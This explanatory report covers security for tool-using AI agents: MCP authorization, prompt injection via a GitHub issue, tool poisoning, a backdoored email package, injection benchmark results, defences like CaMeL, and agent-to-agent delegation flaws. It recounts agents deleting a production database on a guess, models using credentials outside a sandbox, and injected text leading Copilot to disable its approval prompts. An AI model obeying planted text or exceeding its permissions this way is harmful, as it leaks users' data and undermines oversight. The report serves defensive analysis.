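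An instruction not to touch production might not have helped either. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that account is accurate, it could have tried to obey the instruction and still sent the same request. An instruction works only if it is still in the context, the model applies it, and the model has correctly identified what it is about to change. Summarizing a long run can remove the instruction from the context, as the compaction experiments showed.

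The service enforces permissions outside the model by comparing each request with the token's rights and rejecting any request that exceeds them. If the token had covered only domains, `volumeDelete` would have returned an error regardless of the agent's assumptions about staging.

That protection applies only to the token, and the agent may look for another one. The principle of least privilege, giving each program only the access it needs, therefore has to cover everything an agent can reach: settings files, environment variables, and command-line programs where the user is already logged in. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes results that Anthropic reported in November from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios,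 compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

### How MCP grants access

MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard behind buttons such as "Log in with Google". The rules are optional and cover remote servers. A server on the user's computer usually reads its credentials from environment variables or a settings file, so a long-lived token may still be stored on disk.

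Suppose a desktop assistant wants to read documents in a remote file store, an example that the Agentic AI Foundation uses:

1. **Discovery.** The client calls the file store's MCP server without a token. The server refuses and points to a document that names the authorization server, which handles logins and issues tokens. A different company may run it.
2. **Registration.** The client obtains an identifier from the authorization server, unless it already has one. The Model Context Protocol specification allows three methods, including automatic registration on first contact.
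3. **Consent.** The client opens a browser window, where the user logs in and approves certain scopes, the sets of actions that the token will permit.
4. **Token.** The authorization server issues a token for this one MCP server, which the client had to name in its request.
5. **Use.** The client attaches the token to every call. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, that it was the intended recipient and that the scopes cover the call. It can also apply rules of its own.
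6. **Wider scope.** If the assistant later tries to delete a document, the server refuses and names the missing scope. The client can then ask the user to approve it, which the specification calls step-up authorization.

The refusal in the first step can already contain the scope that the client should request:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="...", scope="files:read"
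```

This design suits least privilege, because an agent can start with `files:read` and request more only when a task requires it. But it depends on how the server's developer divides up the scopes. If the server offers a single scope for everything, the user has to grant full access or none. And if the server's refusal doesn't name a scope, the client should request every scope in the server's published list, under the Model Context Protocol rules. That list should contain only the minimum for basic functions, but a developer may well include every scope.

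Scopes accumulate over a long task because, during step-up authorization, clients should request the scopes they already had along with the new one. Otherwise, they could lose access that another part of the job still needs. An agent that needs permission to delete one document at step 30 may still have it at step 200, after a summary has replaced the part of the conversation that explained why it was needed.

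### What the 2026 revision tightened

Before the July 2026 revision, the June 2025 Model Context Protocol specification already bound tokens to one server by requiring clients to name the server they wanted a token for. Without that rule, a malicious server could reuse a token it had received to access another service that accepted it.

The new rules mostly address the number of authorization servers, or login services, that a client deals with. An ordinary app usually uses one, whereas an MCP host may use a dozen and discover some of them while running. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* explains the mix-up attack this makes possible, in which an attacker gets the client to attribute a response to the wrong authorization server. The client may then send a login secret to the attacker. The revision has clients verify which authorization server a response came from. Clients must also store their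 credentials separately for each authorization server, never use them with another one, and register again if an MCP server changes its authorization server.

For long tasks, the Agentic AI Foundation points to clearer rules on step-up authorization and refresh tokens. A client can exchange a refresh token for a new access token when the old one expires, so a job that takes days can continue without another login. Short-lived access tokens limit the damage from a stolen one, but they don't make the agent stop and ask the user again.

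Older servers will take time to catch up. All the servers in Mehan's small audit still used 2025 versions. Servers written to MCP's original authorization rules, from March 2025, predate even the requirement to bind tokens to a server.

None of these rules would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the agent didn't use MCP. It sent its request directly to Railway's ordinary API from the command line. Railway's MCP server is safer because users log in through a browser and choose which workspaces and projects the agent may access, the tokens are short-lived, and the server offers only a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's conclusion that an agent therefore can't "go rogue" is too strong, because an agent that can also run shell commands can bypass the MCP server if it finds another token on the disk.

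### Why a valid token isn't enough

Railway's API checked the token, found it valid and deleted the volume. Abdelwahab notes that the API treated the request exactly like one from a deployment script. A token can establish who granted access, which actions it allows and which server it is for. It contains nothing about the task the user assigned, so the service can't check whether a deletion serves that task.

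Narrower scopes reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. An agent assigned to delete old test volumes needs permission to delete volumes, which also lets it delete the wrong one. The next section covers how an attacker can exploit the same permission through instructions hidden in data.

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a person typing the volume's name or answering a text message. That would tie the permission to one action, although approval prompts have weaknesses on long runs. It would also stop every automated script that deletes volumes for legitimate reasons. Railway chose a delay instead. Since late April, its API has waited 48 hours before erasing a deleted volume, and existing scripts work as before, according to its changelog (Railway, 2026).

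### Ways to undo an action

Services can make an agent's mistakes reversible in several ways:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged changes | The agent's changes wait in a list until somebody reviews and applies them | The reviewer may overlook the harmful one |
| Delayed deletion | The service marks data as deleted and erases it later | Nobody may notice in time |
| Checkpoints | The service saves the system's state so the user can return to it | A return discards later work and leaves outside services unchanged |
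| Compensating actions | A new action offsets the old one, such as a refund after a wrong charge | The original action still happened, and others may have reacted to it |

The length of a delay matters most when agents work unattended. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon. Crane noticed at once, but if nobody had looked until Monday, a 48-hour window would already have closed.

Replit's checkpoints can restore data without copying the whole database each time, because the database keeps a history of its changes. When a user selects a checkpoint from three days ago, the service creates a branch, a separate version of the database as it was at that moment, and connects a preview of the app to it. The user can test this preview without affecting the live app. If the user confirms the rollback, the branch replaces the current database. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*,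 a checkpoint also includes the project's files and the agent's conversation.

Restored data may not match the records in outside systems. After Crane loaded PocketOS's three-month-old backup, newer customers no longer had accounts in its database, but the payment company Stripe still had them on record and continued to bill them.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that permission systems classify each action, before an agent carries it out, as exactly restorable, possible to compensate for, difficult to recover from, or irreversible. Even an action with an undo command is exactly restorable only if somebody has saved the earlier state and has the authority to restore it, the method has passed a test, and restoring wouldn't destroy later work or leave irreversible effects outside the system. Railway's off-site copies met the first condition on 24 April, but Crane didn't know about them and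 couldn't restore them himself. In replays of recorded agent runs, the proposed system covered more of the risky actions but asked for slightly more approvals of harmless ones, so it didn't reduce interruptions.

### How well agents recover

*UndoBench* measures whether agents can repair their work after a fault. It runs each task twice under the same conditions, once undisturbed and once with a fault. It counts recoveries only where the undisturbed run succeeded, so that an agent's inability to do the task isn't mistaken for a failure to recover.

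A stronger model evidently doesn't guarantee better recovery when a service's reply is lost. In the main study, two small Llama models completed 83.5 per cent of undisturbed runs. When a service made the requested change but its reply got lost, they recovered in 46.7 per cent of the runs that counted. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 together completed 79.2 per cent of undisturbed runs, and with simple automatic retries they recovered in only 21.5 per cent.

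Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. The table shows recovery rates for the two newer models on four multi-stage tasks, such as deploying a new version of a service and then redirecting traffic to it.

| Method | Fault before any change | Fault halfway through | Reply lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77 per cent | 0 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Idempotency keys, where the service accepts them | 77 per cent | 0 per cent | 46 per cent |
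| Local record of the agent's calls | 77 per cent | 0 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Checking before a retry | 77 per cent | 26 per cent | 75 per cent |

When a failure comes before any change, a retry is safe and more elaborate methods add nothing. After a failure halfway through, the agent has to deal with a partly changed state. Checking that state rescued only one of the four tasks, the deployment, where the agent found that the new version was already running and could go on to redirect the traffic. In the git task, an interrupted operation had left a lock file that blocked further commands, and the retry failed because nothing removed the file.

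These results come from only twelve tasks in the main study and four in the timing comparison, with one fault per run. They also provide little evidence about undoing actions. *UndoBench* leaves checkpoints out of the comparison because an agent can't save and restore the state of a remote payment service. It leaves out compensating actions because the agents had no ready-made operations for reversing what they had done. Its classification includes faults during such a reversal, such as a refund that times out, but its experiments don't test them.

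## Instructions hidden in data: the GitHub server demonstration

No attacker was involved in the deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS, but an outsider can also make an agent misuse its permissions by leaving text where the agent will read it. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model wrongly follows text in the data it reads as an instruction. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a May 2025 demonstration in which a public bug report led an agent to publish its user's private information.

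The researchers connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's official MCP server. The demo account had one public repository, a simple Pacman game, and several private ones. The attack went as follows:

1. The researchers filed an issue (a bug report or request) in the public repository, as any GitHub user could. It contained instructions for an agent.
2. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues.
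3. The agent read the planted issue and followed it.
4. It fetched information from the private repositories.
5. It opened a pull request, a proposed change, in the public repository and included what it had found.

Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, a plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

The agent needed each of these permissions for ordinary work. It had to read issues to do what the user asked, a developer's assistant often needs access to private code, and coding agents routinely open pull requests. Together, the permissions let a stranger's text cause the agent to move private data somewhere public. The server's code worked as intended, so GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the server.

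By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The demonstration proves that the attack was possible but doesn't show how often it would have worked. Invariant Labs also sells the kind of monitoring software it recommends.

### Three conditions for a leak

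Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the three conditions behind this attack the "lethal trifecta". The agent can read private data, it reads content an attacker may have written, and it can send data where the attacker can see it. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, even if the model follows the planted instructions.

| Remedy | Condition it removes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
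| A token for the public repository only | Private data | The agent can't help with private code |
| One repository per session | Private data, while the agent works on a public repository | Some tasks need two repositories |
| Showing the agent only issues written by project members | Untrusted content, unless members paste in outside text | The agent misses reports from the public |
| Read-only access to GitHub | The way out through GitHub | Another connected tool may still send data |
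| Scanning calls for credentials | The way out, for credentials only | Other private information passes |
| Approval of every pull request | The way out, if the reviewer notices the leak | The reviewer has to read each one |

Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session. Software outside the model can enforce this by checking that each call names the same repository as the one before. The harness would also have to stop the agent from carrying notes between sessions, since private text saved in one session could otherwise reach a public repository in the next.

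In August 2025, GitHub added a scan for credentials in tool calls that involve public repositories (GitHub, 2025). The scan blocks a common way of stealing passwords and access tokens, but it would probably not have stopped this leak, because a salary or a travel plan doesn't look like a credential.

Theft requires all three conditions, but an attacker who wants to cause damage needs only untrusted content and a tool that can do harm. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email leads the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user misses the deadline, though no data leaves the mailbox.

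### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew of a similar problem long before language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user without access to that directory named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

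In the GitHub demonstration, the agent is the deputy. The attacker can write issues but can't open the private repositories. The agent can open them because the server works through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. GitHub's permission check passes because the request comes with the user's valid token.

A conventional program can avoid the confusion by using the requester's permissions for each request. Hardy's compiler, for instance, could have opened the output file with the user's rights instead of its own. This is much harder for an agent. The harness can identify which tool result came from a stranger's issue, but the model processes the whole context together, and its tool call doesn't record which sentence prompted it.

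### One context for every server

A web page can mislead any browsing agent through prompt injection, even without MCP. Tool protocols widen the problem by making it easy to combine tools from many owners in one context, where tool definitions and results appear alongside the user's instructions. Chat formats mark which text came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to treat the two differently, but a model can fail to apply what it learned.

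A malicious tool definition can influence the model even if the model never calls the tool. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. *MCPTox* (2025), an early benchmark, tested it with 1,312 cases based on 45 real MCP servers. OpenAI's o1-mini followed the planted instructions in 72.8 per cent of cases, and every model refused in fewer than 3 per cent. These models are long out of date, so the rates are only of historical interest.

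Servers from different owners also share the agent's context. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, explains how text from one compromised server can affect later calls to uncompromised servers. A weather server has no access to the user's email, but it can return an instruction to forward a message. If the agent complies, the email server receives the request from a trusted agent. The rules that bind a token to one server don't prevent this, because each call uses the correct token.

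Finally, a tool's definition can change after the user has accepted it. MCP lets servers update their tools, and a client that fetches the new list may pass it to the model without asking the user again. A harmless tool can then gain a malicious description weeks after it was installed. This is called a rug pull. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft recommends a registry that pins tool definitions, which means it stores the approved versions and detects changes. A harness could then block a changed tool until a person has reviewed it.

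### An email tool that copied every message

Pinning a definition doesn't reveal a change in the code behind it. In September 2025 Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through Postmark. An independent developer had published it without Postmark's involvement on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, where it had about 1,500 downloads a week.

The first 15 versions worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Those emails could include password resets, invoices and internal messages. The developer removed the package from npm after the discovery, but copies already installed kept working.

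The model chose the right tool and wrote the right recipient, and the server then added a second recipient, so this was not a prompt injection. Better training couldn't have prevented it, and neither could an approval prompt, which would have shown a normal email. Restricting the server's network access to Postmark wouldn't have stopped it either, because the copies were also sent through Postmark.

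Users could have protected themselves by pinning the package to one version and reviewing the code before each update. Users of a remote server can't do this, because its owner can change the code at any time without the client noticing. In either case, users can't tell from clean early versions what a later one will do.

### How often injections succeed

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported the results of a large public competition in which 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2 per cent of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant.

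Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for a single turn. The test didn't include longer attacks, in which the attacker adapts to the agent's replies. Successes rose steadily with the number of attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

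Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, turned such attacks into a benchmark. A later version had 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. Anthropic published results from it in September 2026, in the system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
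|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 per cent | 0.7 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 per cent | 3.6 per cent | 4.8 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 per cent | 4.9 per cent | 6.5 per cent |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2 per cent at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24 and 53 per cent. The Claude models ran without defences aimed specifically at injection, whereas Gray Swan tested the others as their developers offer them to the public. Fable 5.1 did worst when operating a graphical interface, at 4.1 per cent after 15 attempts. In the tool-use scenarios, which are closest to ordinary MCP calls, the figure was 0.0 per cent.

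Results on the benchmark depend heavily on how recently it was updated. In July, Anthropic reported a rate of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, less than half the September figure. The benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks between the two reports. The September tests also included Anthropic's safety classifiers, which pass some requests to an older model, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

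According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also more vulnerable to attacks through tools and outside content than to attacks directly through the chat, where it rarely failed. In Anthropic's July comparison, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time with one attempt and 20.0 per cent with 15.

### Why long runs are more exposed

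A long run gives an attacker more attempts. If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.4 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 5.8 per cent of the time, slightly above the measured 4.8 per cent. An agent may read only one issue to answer a question, but it reads hundreds if it spends an afternoon sorting a public issue tracker, where an attacker can easily file 15.

Planted text can also outlast the run in which the agent read it. Many agents save notes to a memory that later sessions load automatically. If an injected instruction gets into these notes, the agent may later mistake it for something its user wanted, without seeing the web page or email that would have made it look suspicious. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a single injection could store instructions in ChatGPT's memory that sent the user's later conversations to an attacker,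 until OpenAI closed that route. Poisoned memory remains a problem, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists it among four attacks on agents that researchers published within about ten days in July.

Configuration files carry a similar risk, because an agent that can edit its own settings can remove its own limits. In 2025 Rehberger showed that injected text could lead GitHub Copilot to turn off its approval prompts in a settings file and then run commands without approval. Microsoft fixed this that August. A harness can prevent such attacks by keeping its settings outside the folders the agent can write to.

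Compaction may also make planted text harder to recognise, because the summary may keep a request but omit that it came from an issue filed by a stranger. The compaction experiments covered earlier tested whether summaries lose the user's rules, but not whether they lose the origin of other text, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Can better-trained models solve it?

The case for relying on training is that attack success rates have fallen quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a 2025 test, very strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 63 per cent within 100 attempts. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attackers working through a graphical interface still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6 per cent of cases within 200 attempts, and in 57.1 per cent with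 safeguards active. The tests differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable.

By July, Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's Claude Code, was calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In browser tests covering 129 scenarios, no attacks worked on Opus 5 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards active. These safeguards combine probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also mentions OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

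Supporters can add that real attackers have a harder job than testers, because they don't know which model, tools and instructions the target uses, and repeated attempts may attract attention. If the success rate is low enough, companies could manage injection like phishing, accepting some losses without giving up useful combinations of tools.

The main objection is that a low attack success rate may apply only to the attacks tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

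Anthropic's own coding tests show the same effect. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from earlier attempts and makes 200 in each of 40 coding scenarios. In July it succeeded in 0.56 per cent of its attempts against Opus 5. For September, Gray Swan also trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the September success rates with thinking mode on.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios broken despite probes |
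|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26 per cent | 56.87 per cent | 12.80 per cent | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70 per cent | 86.87 per cent | 34.09 per cent | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68 per cent | 90.93 per cent | 18.21 per cent | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3 per cent | 19.47 per cent | 15.76 per cent | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 was more resistant than Fable 5.1 to the earlier attacker but much less resistant to the stronger one. A company that chose between them based on the earlier attacker's results would have picked the model that did worse against the stronger attacker. The probes reduced the success rates, but an attacker with 200 attempts could still succeed in nearly every scenario.

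These rates are far higher than a real attacker could expect, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test. In Fable 5.1's row for the stronger attacker without probes, all successful attacks hit Opus 4.8, the older model to which Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier passes suspicious requests. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked, which gives the optimists some support. But the classifier had already removed the requests it found suspicious, so the remaining attacks may have been weaker. Users also get the older model's answers in practice, so the cybersecurity safeguard made another kind of attack easier.

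The perfect browser scores are weaker evidence than they look. In the September version of that test, Anthropic's testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then used them on newer models, without adapting them to the safeguards that stopped them. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successes would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7 per cent of scenarios.

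Training and probes clearly make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, but they don't limit the damage when one succeeds. If an agent has access to payroll data or customer records, a single successful attack can do serious harm.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Some designs accept that a model may follow planted text and restrict what the text can influence. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It uses two models and an interpreter, a program that runs the plan and checks each step. For the request in the GitHub demonstration, a simplified plan might look like this:

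```python
issues = list_issues(repo="public-repo")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these issues", issues)
show_user(summary)
```

1. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. It never reads the issues.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the issues.
3. The reading model summarises them. It has no tools, so planted text can't make it call one.
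4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, it checks these records against security policies and blocks the call or asks the user if they don't allow it.

The planted issue would have failed here because the plan contains no step that reads a private repository, and nothing in an issue can add one. If the user did ask for a pull request based on private code, the interpreter would have a record that the text came from a private repository and could block it from being sent to a public one.

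The guarantee holds however persuasive the planted text is, provided that the interpreter is correct and the policies cover the action. It doesn't cover the content of an answer, so an attacker could still make the reading model produce a false summary, and a user who believes it may take the harmful action themselves. CaMeL also wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, because it controls the calls that reach a server, not what the server does with them.

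On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks with its guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence. That loss of seven percentage points is small for a bank but perhaps too large for a personal assistant. In some of the lost tasks, the user wants the agent to act on what it reads, such as "do what the email asks". The planning model can't write the steps in advance because only the email contains them.

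Long tasks are likely to suffer more, although AgentDojo doesn't measure this. An agent that fixes reported bugs has to read a report before it can decide which files to open. It also needs to recover from errors, and a planning model that isn't allowed to read untrusted text can't read an error message that contains some. A plan can include branches for foreseeable cases, but an agent that makes a hundred calls will probably meet many that nobody foresaw.

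Microsoft's FIDES is more flexible. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as using information flow control, in which software labels data and restricts where it may go. The agent can plan step by step, and the labels show whether its context contains private or untrusted data. A policy might let an agent send email freely until it reads an outside web page, then require approval. On a long run, the agent will usually have read something untrusted early. FIDES can store such data in variables to keep it out of the planner's context. But if the planner has to read the data to continue, the policy will restrict every later step, and the agent must stop or ask a person.

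## Trust between connected agents: the flaws disclosed in October 2026

CaMeL splits a task between two models to limit what planted text can do. Developers more often divide long tasks for practical reasons. Several agents can work at the same time, each with its own context and a short list of tools, and part of the job may need an agent that belongs to another company. Whenever one agent hands work to another, the receiving agent has to decide whether to trust the request.

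In October 2026 the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin announced that five organisations, including Google and the French government's digital directorate, had fixed the same kind of flaw in their MCP servers. He sees the flaws as evidence of a wider weakness in how agent protocols connect.

### Handing work to another agent

A main agent and its subagents usually share a harness, which passes work between them. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents that different teams build and run. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation in June. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the developers finalised version 1.0 in March 2026 and that the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation in August.

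The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a restaurant's agent that has to order ingredients urgently. A supplier's agent makes itself available by publishing an Agent Card, a file at a standard address on its website. This invented card uses the fields in Ghumare's samples:

```json
{
  "name": "Vegetable supplier",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0", "url": "..."}
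  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false},
  "skills": [
    {"id": "take_order", "name": "Take an order",
     "description": "Quotes prices and delivers vegetables",
     "tags": ["food"], "examples": ["20 kg of tomatoes by Friday"]}
  ]
}
```

An order then proceeds as follows:

1. The restaurant's agent reads the card to find out what the supplier's agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in.
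2. It sends a message, such as "Deliver 20 kg of tomatoes by Friday".
3. The supplier's agent opens a task with its own identifier and reports the state, for instance `WORKING`.
4. If it needs an answer or a login, it pauses the task as `INPUT_REQUIRED` or `AUTH_REQUIRED`.
5. It returns the result, called an artifact, and marks the task `COMPLETED`. A task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected.

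By default, the sender's call stays open until the task ends or pauses. This works for a five-second task, but the call may time out during a twenty-minute one. For longer work, the sender can ask for an immediate reply and then check the task's state at intervals, receive updates over an open connection, or register a web address for notifications.

The main difference from an MCP tool call is who plans the work:

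| | MCP tool call | A2A task |
|---|---|---|
| What the caller sends | A function's name and arguments | A request as text, files or structured data |
| Who chooses the steps | The calling agent | The receiving agent |
| What the caller can see | The tool's definition and its result | The card, messages, task state and result |
| Support for long jobs | The optional Tasks extension | Built in |

A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends using both protocols in one system, with MCP for tools and A2A for communication between agents. The restaurant's agent reads its stock records through MCP and negotiates with suppliers through A2A. A supplier's agent may call its own MCP servers to fill the order.

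### Five servers with the same kind of flaw

Mohiuddin's reports concern server-side request forgery, in which an MCP server accepts all or part of a web address from an agent and sends a request there without checking where the address really leads. Many servers run inside an organisation's network and can reach systems that outsiders can't. Someone who steers the agent, for example through prompt injection, can use the server to read internal pages or, on some cloud machines, to obtain credentials.

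*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes cases at five organisations. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases followed redirects without checking their destination, so a permitted address could forward a request to an internal one. JPMorgan Chase's server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched pages, but only one checked the address against a list of approved sites. Weaviate, a database company, now restricts its Google module to Google's own hosts. France's interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) runs a server for the national open-data platform, and that server fetched addresses supplied by others. The fifth organisation was the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia.

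The evidence is strongest for Google. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) credits Mohiuddin, lists no known attacks and rates the flaw's severity at 8.0 out of 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had not added its own rating, according to its *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026). The details about JPMorgan and Weaviate come from Mohiuddin himself. He also says five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have unresolved flaws.

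### A new class of attack or familiar flaws

Mohiuddin had set out his wider argument in May, in the preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026). It presents a "new attack class" in which an attacker enters through one protocol and exploits trust between protocols to gain abilities that only another one offers. In June he submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, under the name Anas Mohiuddin Syed. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, divides such an attack into four steps:

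1. Planted text reaches an agent that uses MCP.
2. The agent follows it and calls an MCP tool against an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which extends its trust in the first agent to the task.
4. The second agent deals with an outside service in the first agent's name.

In the third step, the second agent accepts a manipulated agent's output as an authorised task. Mohiuddin describes this step as a scenario, but the five organisations fixed MCP servers, not handovers through A2A.

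The alternative reading is that attackers are combining prompt injection with well-known web flaws. Google classified its flaw as server-side request forgery, an existing category that isn't specific to agents. IANS's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports that security leaders at the RSAC conference warned in March that MCP was bringing back familiar flaws of this kind. They were speaking about MCP in general, two months before the preprint appeared.

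Mohiuddin predicted in May that if the problem was structural, teams with no shared code or owner would make the same mistake. He counts the five cases as confirmation, but the alternative reading predicts them too, because any program that fetches addresses on request can have the flaw. Five cases are also little evidence of how common the flaw is unless we know how many servers he examined. JPMorgan's case even suggests that using MCP doesn't lead developers to make the mistake. The bank had adapted its server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched the caller's address, and the neighbouring tool already had a check.

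If the flaws are ordinary ones, each owner can repair its own server, as Google did without changing MCP. If there is a weakness between protocols, those repairs aren't enough. Suppose planted text in an email leads the restaurant's agent to ask a payment agent to settle a false invoice. The attacker gets the money even though both agents have valid logins and every server works as designed. None of the October fixes would prevent this. Mohiuddin is right that fixing each server separately leaves a gap, but the five flaws aren't evidence that anyone has exploited it.

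### What a handover leaves out

Suppose a chef authorises the restaurant's agent to spend up to £60 on tomatoes for Friday's menu. The agent passes the job to a purchasing agent, which is allowed to spend up to £5,000 on behalf of the whole restaurant group.

| Question | What the chef decided | What the purchasing agent can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The chef | That the restaurant's agent has logged in |
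| For what purpose? | Tomatoes for Friday's menu | Nothing beyond the wording of the message |
| Within what limits? | £60 | Its own limit of £5,000 |

If the message omits the chef's limit, the purchasing agent may accept a price of £600. Stating the limit helps if the restaurant's agent is working properly, but it doesn't prove what the chef approved, because a manipulated agent could write that the chef had approved £600. At each further handover, an agent can also drop the limit when it rephrases the request, much as compaction drops a user's rules.

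A2A doesn't prevent this by itself. Its tasks have an identifier, a state, a history and results, and its messages carry content. In Ghumare's description, neither has a dedicated field for the person behind a request or what that person permitted. Developers can include this information in the content, but the receiving agent then needs a reason to trust it.

### Identity, narrower authority and checks

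If each agent has its own identity, instead of borrowing one from a user or another agent, the receiver can tell which agent is calling, and an owner can block one agent without locking out the rest. A2A supports this in part, since the card lists the login methods and the address that accepts tasks can require a login. But an agent's owner writes the card, so the card's list of skills is no more trustworthy than an MCP server's hints. In one scenario in *Protocol Pivoting*, a malicious agent impersonates another to gain access to MCP tools.

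MCP's login rules are optional. A login wouldn't have helped the chef anyway, because it would have confirmed the identity of the restaurant's agent without checking whether the agent's request was right.

Delegated authority should therefore shrink at each handover. If the chef permits a set of actions *P*, and the agents in the chain have their own limits *L₁* to *Lₖ*, the last agent should be able to do at most

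*P* ∩ *L₁* ∩ *L₂* ∩ … ∩ *Lₖ*.

The symbol ∩ means that an action has to be in every set. A handover can remove permissions but never add any, so the purchasing agent could spend £60 on this task and not £5,000. To enforce this, the receiver needs the limits in a form that the agents in between can't alter, such as a digitally signed token.

Since 2020, OAuth has had an extension called Token Exchange that covers part of this. An agent can exchange its token for one that is meant for the next service, permits fewer actions and records who is acting for whom. However, a scope such as `orders:write` doesn't include a price limit or a purpose. MCP's rule that a token is valid for only one server stops an agent from passing on its own token, but it doesn't specify how much the next token should permit. For purchases, the Agentic AI Foundation's restaurant example adds another protocol, AP2, which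 provides verifiable proof that somebody authorised the order. A refund or a deletion would need similar proof. Syed's draft leaves attacks that cross protocols to "further analysis".

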